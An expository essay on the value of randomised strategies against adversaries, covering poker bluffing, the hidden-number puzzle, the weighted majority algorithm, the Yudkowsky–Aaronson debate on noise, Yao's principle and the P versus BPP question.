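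Zollman also describes a version of poker, based on work by Bellman and Blackwell from 1949, in which cards replace the moods. Both players put $1 into the pot. The responder's card shows 0.5, and both players can see it. Only the bettor can see the bettor's card, which is equally likely to show any number from 0 to 1. The bettor may add $2, and the responder must then either match it, in which case the higher number wins, or give up the pot. The bettor should always bet with a number above 0.5 and bluff half the time with a number below it. One bet in three is then a bluff, so matching leaves the responder no better or worse off than giving up. The bettor can toss a coin to decide when to bluff. Betting on every number below 0.25 and passing between 0.25 and 0.5 works equally well, because the responder can't see the bettor's card.

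Zollman concludes from these cases that a player needs the opponent to be uncertain about what the player will do. The player's own uncertainty is at most a means to that, so a player who can be unpredictable in another way does not need a coin. Zollman acknowledges that the maximin mixture is safe, but expected-utility theory gives safety no weight of its own, so an argument from safety needs another premise.

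A difference in skill may give a player reason to guard against the worst case. According to Zollman, the poker player Annie Duke found that Erik Seidel, who knew her play well, adapted faster than she did whenever she changed her approach. She switched to a strategy that minimised her largest possible loss, and won. One match is weak evidence that the strategy worked, but her reasoning suits a player who doubts she can out-predict her opponent.

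A player can replace the coin with something else the opponent can't see, such as a mood or a hidden card. Gibbard imagines two robots that play a clapping game called ampeh, in which each jumps on one foot. One robot tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to avoid this. Each can read the other's program. If both programs are deterministic, at least one robot must be unable to predict the other's move in time, because they can't both succeed on the same jump. The robot with less computing ability is at risk however cleverly its designers wrote its program. A random draw removes this risk, and so does a pseudorandom one if the opponent can't see how the robot generates it.

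### The hidden number

*Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal*, a 2022 LessWrong post, presents a puzzle in which the value of a private draw is especially surprising. An opponent who knows your algorithm picks two different numbers. An arbiter secretly tosses a fair coin to decide which one to show you, and you must say whether it is the larger. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the task is to do better whatever the two numbers are.

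The post suggests starting with an opponent who may use only 0, 1 and 2. If you see 0 you say "smaller", and if you see 2 you say "larger", so the only real decision is what to say on seeing 1. The table shows your chance of being right:

| Opponent's pair | Say "smaller" on 1 | Say "larger" on 1 | Toss a fair coin on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
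| Guarantee | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

For arbitrary numbers, the solution is to choose a strictly increasing function P with values between 0 and 1, and to say "larger" with probability P(x) on seeing x. Call the opponent's numbers A and B, with A less than B. Half the time you see B and are right with probability P(B). Half the time you see A and are right with probability 1 − P(A). Your overall chance of being right is

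½ P(B) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(B) − P(A)).

This is more than 1/2 for every pair, because P is strictly increasing. One suitable function is P(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Using it wins 61.6% of the time when the numbers are 0 and 1, but only about 50.001% when they are 10 and 11.

The information theorist Thomas Cover posed the puzzle with two slips of paper in *Pick the Largest Number* (1987). *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) traces the idea to earlier statistical work by David Blackwell and Bruce Hill. Cover's solution is to draw a random threshold T and say "larger" if the number you see is at least T. You are right half the time if T falls below both numbers or above both, and always right if it falls between them. This is the same rule as before, with P(x) as the probability that T is at most x.

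No deterministic rule can beat 1/2 on every pair. Such a rule gives a fixed answer for each number, and it beats 1/2 on a pair only if it gives "smaller" for the lower number and "larger" for the higher. To beat 1/2 on the pair 1 and 2, the answer for 2 must be "larger", but to beat 1/2 on the pair 2 and 3, it must be "smaller".

However, the randomised rule's advantage has no positive lower bound. As x runs through the whole numbers, P(x) can rise by at most 1 in total, so among any 1,000 successive steps at least one is no bigger than 1/1,000. An opponent who knows P can find that step and limit your chance to at most 50.05%. By searching further, the opponent can bring it as close to 1/2 as they like.

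Commenters under the post suggest that the opponent should use numbers very close together, or very large ones. This works against a known P, but Gnedin calls it a fallacy that closeness makes an opponent strong in general. Suppose the opponent always writes a multiple of 3 and the next whole number, such as 6 and 7 or 300 and 301. A player who knows this can win every time, because only the larger number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. A strong opponent makes the number you see uninformative. Choosing a whole number from 1 to 100 at random and writing it down with its successor does this for every number except 1 and 101. No strategy then wins more than 50.5% of the time, and Gnedin shows that a random threshold guarantees that win rate against any opponent limited to the numbers from 1 to 101.

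With unlimited numbers, the guarantee falls to 1/2 for every rule, so maximin no longer separates the random threshold from blind guessing. The random threshold is still better, because it has a higher chance of being right on every pair. Gnedin points out that in finite games, unlike this one, a choice that is strictly worse in every state can never be a maximin choice. The minimax theorem does not apply to the unlimited game, and the opponent has no best strategy, since any mixture of pairs leaves you some advantage that another mixture would reduce.

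For a Bayesian, a random threshold's chance of winning is an average of the chances for fixed thresholds. Given any prior over the opponent's pairs, some fixed threshold does at least as well as this average, so it also wins more than half the time. Suppose you believe the two numbers are independent draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Saying "larger" whenever the number you see is at least 1/2 wins 3/4 of the time, while a threshold drawn at random from the same range wins only 2/3. But an opponent who learns that your threshold is fixed at 1/2 can write 0.6 and 0.7, and you will then win only half the time.

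## Combining expert predictions

A forecaster who predicts every day can learn from past results, unlike someone who guesses once about a hidden number. Suppose a forecaster must say each morning whether a share price will rise or fall, and can first hear the predictions of n advisers. Computer scientists call these advisers *experts*, even if none of them predicts well. The forecaster assumes nothing about how the price behaves, so no method can guarantee frequent correct predictions. A more modest aim is to make only a few more mistakes than the best expert.

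A simple vote doesn't achieve this. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, points out that the majority may be wrong every day while one expert is always right. The *weighted majority algorithm*, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1989, therefore takes the experts' records into account:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, add up the weights on each side and predict the heavier side.
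3. Once the outcome is known, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong.
4. Return to step 2.

Let M be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes, m the number the best expert makes, and W the total weight at the end. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at n, so W is at most n(3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, the final weight of the best expert. Hence

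(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

If there are 16 experts and the best one makes 20 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41 × 24, or about 58, mistakes. This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, however the experts' errors are related.

The experts can start with different weights. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) applies the algorithm to an infinite list of experts by giving expert i a starting weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1. By the same argument, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(mᵢ + log₂(i(i + 1))) mistakes for every i, where mᵢ is the number of mistakes expert i makes.

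### Following an expert at random

The randomised version changes only step 2. It picks one expert, with probability proportional to weight, and repeats that expert's prediction. Let F be the fraction of the weight on the wrong side in a given round. The chance of a mistake in that round is F, so the expected number of mistakes, E[M], is the sum of these fractions over all rounds. Halving the wrong weights multiplies the total by 1 − F/2, which is at most e^(−F/2). Multiplying over all rounds gives

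(1/2)^m ≤ W ≤ n e^(−E[M]/2), and so E[M] ≤ 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

In the example with 16 experts, this is about 33 instead of 58.

The improvement comes from rounds in which the experts are almost evenly split. If 51% of the weight is wrong, the deterministic algorithm makes a full mistake while the total weight falls by only about a quarter. The randomised version makes about half a mistake on average for the same fall in weight. If 49% is wrong, the deterministic algorithm makes no mistake, so the coin is a handicap in that round. A run of four rounds with two experts, from Sauerwald (2022), in *Online Learning with Experts*, consists entirely of rounds that are bad for the deterministic algorithm:

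| Round | Weights | Experts' predictions | Outcome | Deterministic prediction | Randomised chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | up, down | down | up | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1 | up, down | up | down | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2 | down, up | up | down | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/2 | up, down | up | down | 2/3 |

The deterministic algorithm is wrong four times and the randomised one 7/3 times on average, while each expert is wrong twice.

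If the forecaster multiplies wrong experts' weights by 3/4 instead of halving them, Charikar's general formula gives a randomised bound of 1.15m + 4 ln n. This bound is slightly higher than the one for halving when the best expert makes 20 mistakes, but lower when the best expert makes 200 (241 instead of 283). As the penalty gets milder, the number multiplying m approaches 1. It approaches 2 in the corresponding deterministic bound, which Hazan (2019) derives in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*.

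### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky chose to discuss this algorithm in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* because it seemed to be a proven counterexample to his view that noise never helps. The randomised version reminded him of someone who knows that 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue and guesses blue only 70% of the time. That person is right 58% of the time but would be right 70% of the time by always guessing blue.

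His explanation for the coin's advantage is that the bound of 58 describes an extraordinarily hostile environment. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, barely half the weight is wrong, and whenever it is right, no expert is wrong, so the weights don't change. The bound of 33 holds only because this environment has no access to the random draws. An adversary with the copied string he imagines could make the randomised version wrong in every round too. He also rules out two harmless explanations. The coin doesn't help the algorithm explore, because the weights change in the same way whatever the algorithm predicts. It doesn't make up for bad experts either, because the proof would still hold if every expert were right at least 60% of the time.

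The difference between a firm limit of 58 mistakes and an average of 33 matters little here, although several commenters objected that it makes the two bounds not comparable. If the sequence of outcomes is fixed in advance, the draws are independent, so the variance of the number of mistakes is no greater than its mean. The standard deviation is then at most about 6, and 58 mistakes would be more than four standard deviations above the average.

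Yudkowsky also argues that a smaller upper bound on errors does not show that an algorithm is better. Someone may prove that one method makes at most 1,000 errors and another at most 100. A better proof might later lower the first method's limit to 90, and in practice both methods might make 8 errors. He predicts that if some experts are right more than half the time, the deterministic version will do better on real problems, where the environment is usually not "an adversarial telepath".

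Suppose the forecaster is sure that one expert is right two times out of three, independently in each round, but has no idea which. That expert is half as likely to be wrong as right, so Bayes's rule halves the weight of every expert who was wrong, relative to the others. The prediction with more total weight behind it is always the more probable one. The weighted majority algorithm therefore does what an expected-utility maximiser with this prior would do, and under this prior tossing a coin can't improve on it, as the Bayesian argues.

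A commenter, Richard, tested the prediction with a few simulations in which the experts' errors were independent. The randomised version did worse on average than the deterministic one. Both made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allow, but more than a vote with the best possible weights, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for an expert who is right with probability p. Sauerwald, who also simulated the deterministic algorithm with independent experts, notes that other machine-learning methods work much better in that setting, and that the algorithm is meant to provide a worst-case guarantee.

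Independent errors favour voting over picking an expert at random, because they tend to cancel out. If five experts are each right 70% of the time, independently, their majority is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for an expert picked at random.

Correlated errors can reverse the result even without an adversary. Suppose there are three experts. On a random half of the days all three are right, and on each of the other days only one, chosen at random, is right. Each expert is then right on two-thirds of the days, which meets Yudkowsky's condition. An expert picked at random is wrong on a third of the days, whatever the weights. The weighted vote is wrong on half of the days if any two experts together outweigh the third. If one expert outweighs the other two, the vote follows that expert and is wrong on a third of the days, the same as the random pick.

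This example also shows that another commenter's claim, that the deterministic algorithm satisfies the randomised bound under weak assumptions about the experts, does not always hold. The claim requires the number of rounds in which more than half the weight is wrong to be at most the sum of the fractions F. Here, with equal weights, the number of such rounds is half the number of days, while the sum of the fractions is a third of the number of days.

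Yudkowsky's prediction can therefore fail even without an adversary. But the example fits his more general claim that a method improved by noise must be doing something stupid. A forecaster who noticed the pattern would side with the lone dissenter whenever the experts disagreed, and would never be wrong.

### A limit no better proof can remove

A lower bound rules out any better proof that would bring 58 below 33, although Yudkowsky is right about upper bounds in general. Hazan's proof of the lower bound uses two experts, one who always predicts up and one who always predicts down. An adversary who has the forecaster's deterministic program can work out each prediction and choose the opposite outcome, making the program wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two experts is wrong in each round, so the better one is wrong in at most T/2.

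Over 40 rounds, the program makes 40 mistakes and the best expert makes at most 20. Adding 14 more experts who each copy one of the first two brings the number of experts to 16 and leaves both counts unchanged. So no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 40 mistakes in the earlier example, while the randomised version guarantees an average of at most about 33.

A deterministic program's disadvantage can be larger than a factor of 2. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) concerns programs that classify people who can respond by improving themselves, each in up to Δ ways. An adversary can choose cases so that a deterministic program errs on every one, while at most one of the available rules errs on each. In the worst case, the program makes at least Δ times as many mistakes as the best rule. Randomising may remove this factor, but that has only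 been suggested so far.

These results are about the worst case, and they don't imply that randomising would help anyone predict share prices. They matter more for tasks such as spam filtering, which Hazan gives as an example of prediction with adversarial data. A spammer who has a copy of a deterministic filter can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

The gap is also much larger when the number of rounds is large. Against the two constant experts, an adversary can force any deterministic method to have a regret of at least T/2. If the number of rounds is known in advance, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show how to keep the expected regret below √(½ T ln(n + 1)) + ½ log₂(n + 1) on every sequence. For 16 experts, the figures are:

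| Rounds | Regret an adversary can force on any deterministic method | Limit on the randomised method's expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 500 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | at least 500,000 | 1,192 |

As a share of all rounds, the limit on randomised regret falls from 4% to about 0.1%, while deterministic regret stays at 50% or more. Randomised regret can be smaller still if the best expert makes few mistakes. According to *Robust Online Learning* (2026), the same randomised algorithm with a different setting has regret of order √(L ln n) + ln n, where L is a known limit on the best expert's loss.

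In general, no method, randomised or not, can achieve regret much lower than √(T ln n). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains why with experts whose errors are fair coin tosses. Any forecaster is then wrong in half the rounds on average, but the best expert in hindsight is the luckiest of n and so is wrong less often. With 16 such experts and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest is typically wrong about 472 times. As the numbers of experts and rounds grow, the forecaster's expected regret approaches √(½ T ln n).

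### Stating a probability instead

The argument against deterministic forecasters applies only if they must answer "up" or "down". Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the forecaster state a probability p that the price will rise, and measure its loss as |p − y|, where y is 1 if the price rises and 0 if it falls. This loss equals the probability that someone who predicts "up" with probability p is wrong. The forecaster can therefore state p instead of choosing an answer at random, and the guarantee on the randomised forecaster's expected errors becomes a guarantee on the deterministic forecaster's loss.

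In their version of the game, the adversary even sees p before choosing the outcome, but this helps it little. Against the two constant experts, a forecaster who always states 0.5 loses 0.5 in every round whatever the outcome, while a forecaster who must answer "up" or "down" can lose 1.

Averaging the experts' forecasts works for any convex loss, because the loss of the average forecast is never more than the average of the experts' losses. The squared error (p − y)² is convex. Suppose two experts with equal weights give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 that the price will rise, and it does (y = 1). Their losses are 0.01 and 0.25, so following one of them at random gives an expected loss of 0.13. The average forecast, 0.7, gives a loss of 0.09. Averaging does at least as well as the random draw in every round, so any guarantee on the draw's expected loss also holds for the average.

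Averaging only works if the agent can carry out the average. Hazan's examples include investors and drivers. An investor can put 60% of their money into one share and 40% into another, but a driver has to take a single road, and must draw it at random to get a similar guarantee. Charikar notes that when the experts are algorithms, a weighted vote between them may make little sense, but following one at random still does.

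Under *log loss*, a Bayesian method has a stronger guarantee. The forecaster's loss in each round is −ln q, where q is the probability they gave to what happened. The forecaster starts with a prior of 1/n on each of the n experts, states the weighted average of their probabilities in each round, and then updates the weights by Bayes's rule. The product of the forecaster's probabilities over all rounds is their probability for the whole sequence, and it equals the plain average of the experts' probabilities for that sequence. This average is at least 1/n of the best expert's probability. Taking logarithms shows that the forecaster's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln n.

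For 16 experts, the regret is at most 2.77, whether there are a thousand rounds or a million. This guarantee covers every sequence, including one an adversary picks. The method uses no random bits and does not require the prior to be true. Wanting protection against the worst case therefore justifies randomising only if the agent is also unable to choose a suitable compromise between its options.

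### Adversaries that react

An oblivious adversary is as strong as an adaptive one against a deterministic forecaster, because it can run the forecaster's algorithm in advance and choose the worst sequence of outcomes. Li (2026), in *An Exponential Deterministic—Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds*, credits this observation to Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami.

The randomised bound also holds against an adaptive adversary, provided the forecaster makes a fresh draw in every round. The weights depend only on the experts' predictions and the outcomes, so earlier draws reveal nothing about the next one. The chance of error in each round is still F, which is all the proof uses. If the forecaster instead drew one random number at the start and reused it, the bound could fail, because the adversary could gradually infer the number from the forecaster's predictions.

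This is consistent with the theorem of Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues that randomising adds no power against the strongest adaptive adversary, because that adversary relies on later events to make an earlier choice turn out badly. For example, after a computer discards a page from its fast memory, the adversary can request that page. It can't do the same to a price forecast, which is judged only by that day's price, and the adversary has to choose that price before the random draw.

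In other problems, an oblivious adversary is weaker. In "apple tasting", a learner finds out whether an item is good only by accepting it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) gives a deterministic method for a version in which the learner also chooses the order of the items. Against an adversary who picks the true labels during the game, the method makes at most on the order of √(d n log n) mistakes, where n is now the number of items and d measures how varied the possible labellings are. If the adversary must fix the labels at the start, the learner can use a sample of the items as training data for the rest, which removes the factor √(log n). This factor is about 4 for a million items, much smaller than the gap between deterministic and randomised forecasters over many rounds.

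### When randomness is needed

Randomising is worth much less if one of the available rules is always right. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, note that the best deterministic learner then makes at most twice as many mistakes as any randomised one, provided there is no restriction on how it predicts. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) has a similar result for problems in which several answers may be correct and the learner predicts a set of answers. Randomising can reduce the number of mistakes in these problems by at most a factor that does not grow with the number of rounds.

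Randomising can greatly reduce mistakes when the learner must use one of the available rules in every round, which is called *proper* learning. Suppose exactly one of 2,000 items is special, and each rule labels one item special and the rest ordinary. In each round, a deterministic learner must name an item, and the adversary presents that item and reveals that it is ordinary. The adversary can do this for 1,000 rounds without running out of candidates, so the learner makes 1,000 mistakes. A learner that names an item at random in each round has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong about an ordinary item. Over the same 1,000 rounds, it makes at most about 1.5 mistakes on average, including one when the special item appears.

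A learner free to call every item ordinary would make only one mistake without randomising, but none of the 2,000 rules does this. As with the driver's roads, the sensible compromise is not an option, so the learner chooses at random instead. Chase and Mehalel explain that a learner might be restricted in this way because, for example, the rules are the only moves open to a player in a game or the only feasible decisions. They prove that a randomised proper learner's expected mistakes are at most of order L log T, where L is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best unrestricted deterministic learner. For some collections of rules, no proper learner can do better.

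Li's preprint finds another large gap, this time in how much a learner must consult a program. Suppose the learner must predict which of T wines a customer likes. The wines have a fixed ranking, unknown to the learner, and the customer likes every wine up to some point in it. The learner can submit some wines labelled "liked" or "not liked", and the program returns a complete list of liked wines that fits both the labels and the ranking.

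If the program always returns the shortest list that fits, a deterministic learner's mistakes and calls to the program add up to at least T − 1 in the worst case. A randomised learner due to Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami averages on the order of log T of each. If the program instead returns the list halfway between the shortest and the longest that fit, a deterministic learner can handle 1,000 wines with at most 10 calls and 10 mistakes. If the program reports only whether some list fits, both kinds of learner need a number of calls proportional to T to keep mistakes to order log T. The exponential advantage of randomising therefore depends on how the program chooses among equally valid answers, even if nobody designed it to be an opponent.

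## Random queries and the Aaronson–Yudkowsky exchange

The forecaster sees the same outcomes whatever they predict, but when an agent has to choose where to look, what it sees depends on its choice. Looking in random places can then save it a great deal of work. Scott Aaronson gave two examples in the comments under *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, after a reader asked what he thought of Yudkowsky's argument.

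He began by conceding the Bayesian theorem, which applies to any fixed probability distribution over the inputs. His examples were about the worst input instead.

In the first example, a program must determine whether one-third or two-thirds of the bits in a string of length n are ones, reading as few bits as possible. An adversary who knows a deterministic program can arrange the string so that the first 2n/3 bits it reads are n/3 zeros and n/3 ones. Both answers are still possible, so the program needs 2n/3 + 1 reads, or 2,001 for a string of 3,000 bits. A program that reads 101 random positions and chooses the answer that matches the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand runs, and 101 reads are enough however long the string is.

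Another commenter, Don Geddis, accused Aaronson of changing the standard between the two programs. The deterministic program's answer is certain to be right and the random program's is only probably right, so Geddis wanted both held to the same level of confidence. A later commenter pointed out that a lower standard doesn't help the deterministic program. On any particular string it is either always right or always wrong, so to be right with probability 2/3 on every string, it must always be right.

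Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics. He asked Aaronson to replace the confusing phrase "in the worst case" with "supposing that the environment is an adversarial superintelligence" that can read everything in the program except the bits marked random.

Aaronson agreed that computer scientists typically make this assumption and called their field "mathematicized paranoia". But they make it because they don't presume to know which inputs their programs will receive, not because they believe in an enemy. He also thought it reasonable to keep the random bits from the adversary, since a program can generate them after the input has arrived. This is a good argument for a problem that arises only once, but it does not cover cases like the network monitor, whose answers affect its later inputs.

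### Ones in one half of a string

In the same comment, Aaronson answered Geddis with a second example, in which the random program is never wrong. A string of n bits contains exactly n/4 ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the program must determine which. If n is 1,000, the half containing the ones has 250 of them in its 500 positions. Finding a single 1 is enough to determine the correct half with certainty.

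Suppose a deterministic program has read 250 bits and found only zeros. At least 250 positions in each half are still unread, so the 250 ones could be in either half. An adversary who knows which positions the program reads first can put zeros in all of them and force a 251st read. In general, the adversary can force n/4 + 1 reads. A program that reads the left half in order never needs more than that, because 251 zeros on the left leave only 249 positions there, too few for 250 ones.

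A program that reads random positions has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a one each time, so it needs about 4 reads on average, whatever the string. For a string of a million bits, the average is still about 4, while an adversary can force any deterministic program to make 250,001 reads. Aaronson at first gave the chance as 1/2 and the average as 2, but accepted a commenter's correction that the program has to search both halves.

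A commenter called Silas asked whether Aaronson was now promising a certain answer or only a probable one. Aaronson replied that the answer is always certain and only the number of reads varies. He had claimed that the average number of reads doesn't depend on n, not that some fixed number is always enough.

### The order of maximum and average

Geddis still thought the comparison was unfair because it set the random program's average against the deterministic program's worst case. He proposed a test in which a wrong answer means being shot and the computer stops after a fixed number of reads. A limit of 251 reads guarantees survival with the deterministic program but not with the random one.

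Let T(r, x) be the number of reads when the random draws are r and the string is x. Aaronson averages T over r for each string and then takes the maximum over x. Geddis takes the maximum over both. A deterministic program makes no draws, so its maximum is 251 reads either way. Aaronson therefore compares each program on its worst string and averages only over the random program's draws.

The random program can do slightly better than 4 by tossing a coin to decide which half to start in and then alternating between the halves, reading a random new position each time. If it happens to start in the half with the ones, its first, third and fifth reads each have about a 1 in 2 chance of ending the search, and it needs 3 reads on average. If it starts in the other half, it needs 4. Its average is therefore 3.5 on every string. Here is how it compares with three other programs when n is 1,000:

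| Program | Average over strings and draws | Worst string, average over draws | Worst string and worst draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the left half in order | 126 | 251 | 251 |
| Alternate between halves in a fixed order | 3.5 | 501 | 501 |
| Alternate between halves at random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 501 |
| Pick one half by a coin toss, read it at random | 126 | 126 | 251 |

In the first column, all possible strings are equally likely. A commenter proposed the program in the second row to show that a deterministic method can match the random one, and in that column it does. But an adversary who knows its reading order can arrange the string so that the program doesn't find a one until the 501st read.

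Geddis is right about the last column, where alternating at random is worse than reading the left half in order. The same column gives the result against an all-seeing adversary, because for every sequence of draws some string delays the answer that long. But if the string can't depend on the draws, the third program has less than a one in 10¹⁵ chance of needing more than 100 reads.

Randomising can help even when a program must never exceed 251 reads. Such a program has to stay in one half, because if it read from both, it could see only zeros in 251 reads and still not know the answer. The program in the last row stays in one half and never needs more than 251 reads. Its average number of reads on the worst string is half that of the program in the first row.

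Silas saw the example as another case where the random program benefits only because a clever opponent can't predict it. He compared randomness, as Yudkowsky views it, to poison, which can benefit you only if you use it on others. This fits the table, where the second and third programs differ only when the string is unfavourable to the fixed order. Yudkowsky and Aaronson went on to discuss whether an unfavourable string requires an opponent.

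### Yao's principle

A cleverer random program might seem able to guarantee an average of 2 or 3 reads. Yao's principle, named after the computer scientist Andrew Yao, rules this out. It is the minimax theorem with programs as the acts, inputs as the states and costs in place of payoffs:

min over R of [max over x of E T(R, x)] = max over p of [min over D of Σ p(x) T(D, x)].

Here R is a randomised program, D a deterministic one, x a string and p a probability distribution over strings. The left side is the lowest average number of reads that any randomised program can guarantee. The right side is the average number of reads that the best deterministic program needs under the hardest distribution. To prove that no randomised program can guarantee an average below k reads, it is enough to find one distribution under which every deterministic program averages at least k.

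In Aaronson's example, let all possible strings be equally likely. Until a deterministic program finds a one, it sees only zeros, so it reads positions from a fixed list. If n is large, the chance that it has found nothing after a reads on the left and b on the right is close to

½ (2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ).

For a given number of reads, this is smallest when a and b are as nearly equal as possible. Alternating between the halves is therefore the best deterministic plan. Its average number of reads is the sum of the chances that it is still searching after 0, 1, 2 and more reads:

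1 + 3/4 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/4 + … = 3.5.

So for long strings no randomised program can guarantee an average below 3.5 reads, and the program that alternates at random achieves 3.5. The equal distribution is the least favourable prior, so a Bayesian who holds it also expects 3.5 reads from the fixed alternating order.

### Exploiting structure

Later in the thread, Yudkowsky said that he was making no unusual claims about computational complexity. As practical advice, he wrote that unless the environment really is adversarial, it may be wiser to exploit the ways it departs from randomness than to throw that knowledge away by using a source of noise. He placed himself with the minority of researchers who want to derandomise things.

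Aaronson said he was also an enthusiastic member of that group. But he considers derandomising hard work, and not always possible, because he won't treat the randomness of the problems he faces the same way as the randomness he generates himself.

Yudkowsky answered that once you know your probability distribution, you should use it rather than plan for the worst case. He expected that any environment too orderly for a program to treat as random would probably have enough structure to be worth exploiting. He added that this expectation came from theory, not from experience in the field.

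Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once'". Programmers usually have only a vague idea of a typical input and want the program to work anyway. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, later took Aaronson's side in *the power of noise*. One of his arguments is that software isn't modular if its inputs must follow a particular distribution, because programmers can't safely reuse it elsewhere. A reader objected that a module can declare which inputs it accepts.

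Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, picks one item from a list, separates the others into those below it and those above it, and then sorts each part the same way. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, each step removes only one item, so sorting 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons. Picking items at random takes about 11,000 comparisons on average, whatever the order of the list. The slow case can occur without an adversary choosing the list, because lists that are already sorted are common.

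A programmer who knows this can pick the middle item instead, as Yudkowsky would recommend. One commenter replied that such simple rules perform badly on real data, and that nobody can describe naturally occurring lists well enough to design a reliable rule. Others argued that a program's worst input is easy to describe, and so deserves more weight in a prior that favours simplicity.

Aaronson's string problem shows that a program can use knowledge and random draws together. Suppose you are 90% sure that the ones are in the left half. The best plan is to read four positions on the left, one on the right, and then alternate. If you choose the positions within each half at random, you need about 2.1 reads on average if the ones are on the left and 7 if they are on the right. Weighted by your 90% belief, the average is 2.6 reads instead of 3.5. If you are wrong about the side, you lose some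 of the guarantee, but an adversary still can't force hundreds of reads by arranging the ones within that half.

### P versus BPP

In the string problem, a program is judged only by how much of the string it reads. More often, a program has the whole input and needs time to compute an answer. Computer scientists count a problem as feasible if it can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that deterministic programs can solve in polynomial time. *BPP* contains those that programs with random bits can solve in polynomial time with a chance of error of at most, say, 1/3 on every input. Running the program repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as desired.

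The definition of BPP uses Aaronson's order, averaging over the random bits for each input and setting a requirement that even the worst input must meet. Every problem in P is also in BPP, because a program can ignore its random bits. It is an open question whether BPP contains any other problems, that is, whether randomness ever makes an infeasible problem feasible.

The string problem does not settle this, since reading n/4 + 1 bits takes only polynomial time. The gap matters if the string is exponentially long and the program can read it only by querying an *oracle*, an imaginary black box, one bit at a time. Aaronson notes that his example yields an oracle for which randomness helps. Any proof that P = BPP must therefore use some fact about real computation that fails for some oracles. However, *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) reports that P and BPP are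 equal for almost all oracles.

The same work describes how expert opinion on the question changed. John Gill, who first defined BPP in the 1970s, conjectured that it was larger than P. He knew a general way to remove the randomness, but it took exponential time, and he didn't expect anyone to improve on it much. The obvious method of this kind is to run the program on every possible sequence of random bits and take the majority answer. For a program that uses 1,000 random bits, this takes about 10³⁰¹ runs.

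A good pseudorandom generator would greatly reduce the number of random strings a deterministic program has to try. Suppose a program uses 10,000 random bits, and a generator stretches a 20-bit seed into 10,000 bits that the program can't distinguish from random ones. There are only about a million seeds, so a deterministic program can try them all and take the majority answer. That answer must be correct, because the program is right at least 2/3 of the time with truly random bits. If it were right for half the seeds or fewer on some input, running it on that input would distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

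Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that suitable generators exist, and therefore P = BPP, if some problem solvable in time 2^(cn) needs *circuits* with at least 2^(εn) gates. Here n is the length of the input, c is some constant, and ε is some constant above zero. A circuit is a network of logic gates built for inputs of a given length. The answers to such a problem are so hard for small circuits to predict that a generator can use them in place of coin tosses.

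Most computer scientists find the condition much easier to believe than the claim that randomness adds power. An overwhelming number therefore expect P = BPP, although *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* says they do so "through clenched teeth". Nobody has proved the condition or the equality.

AI companies announced several results in nearby areas in late 2026, but none settles the question. The closest is a lower limit on circuit size in an OpenAI preprint of 24 November. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the preprint implies a limit of n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a, on circuits that check a list for duplicates. Earlier limits for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Independent specialists had not yet confirmed the new limit, which is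 very far from exponential even if it is correct.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. Anthropic's proof passed checks by three independent computer systems. The conjecture concerns the arithmetic operations needed to calculate certain polynomials, so the proofs do not supply the limit on logic gates that Impagliazzo and Wigderson need.

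In October, both companies had also claimed to disprove the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo proposed with Ramamohan Paturi. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* describes the hypothesis as the claim that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Both men are helping to organise an independent review of the disproofs. If the review confirms them, some problems are easier than many researchers assumed. This would not refute the circuit condition, which can hold for harder problems.

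### What equality would concede

A proof that P = BPP would support Jaynes and Yudkowsky on one point. It would show that every yes-or-no problem a randomised program can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time by a deterministic program that is right on every input. Aaronson also expects that P = BPP, so he and Yudkowsky don't disagree about this.

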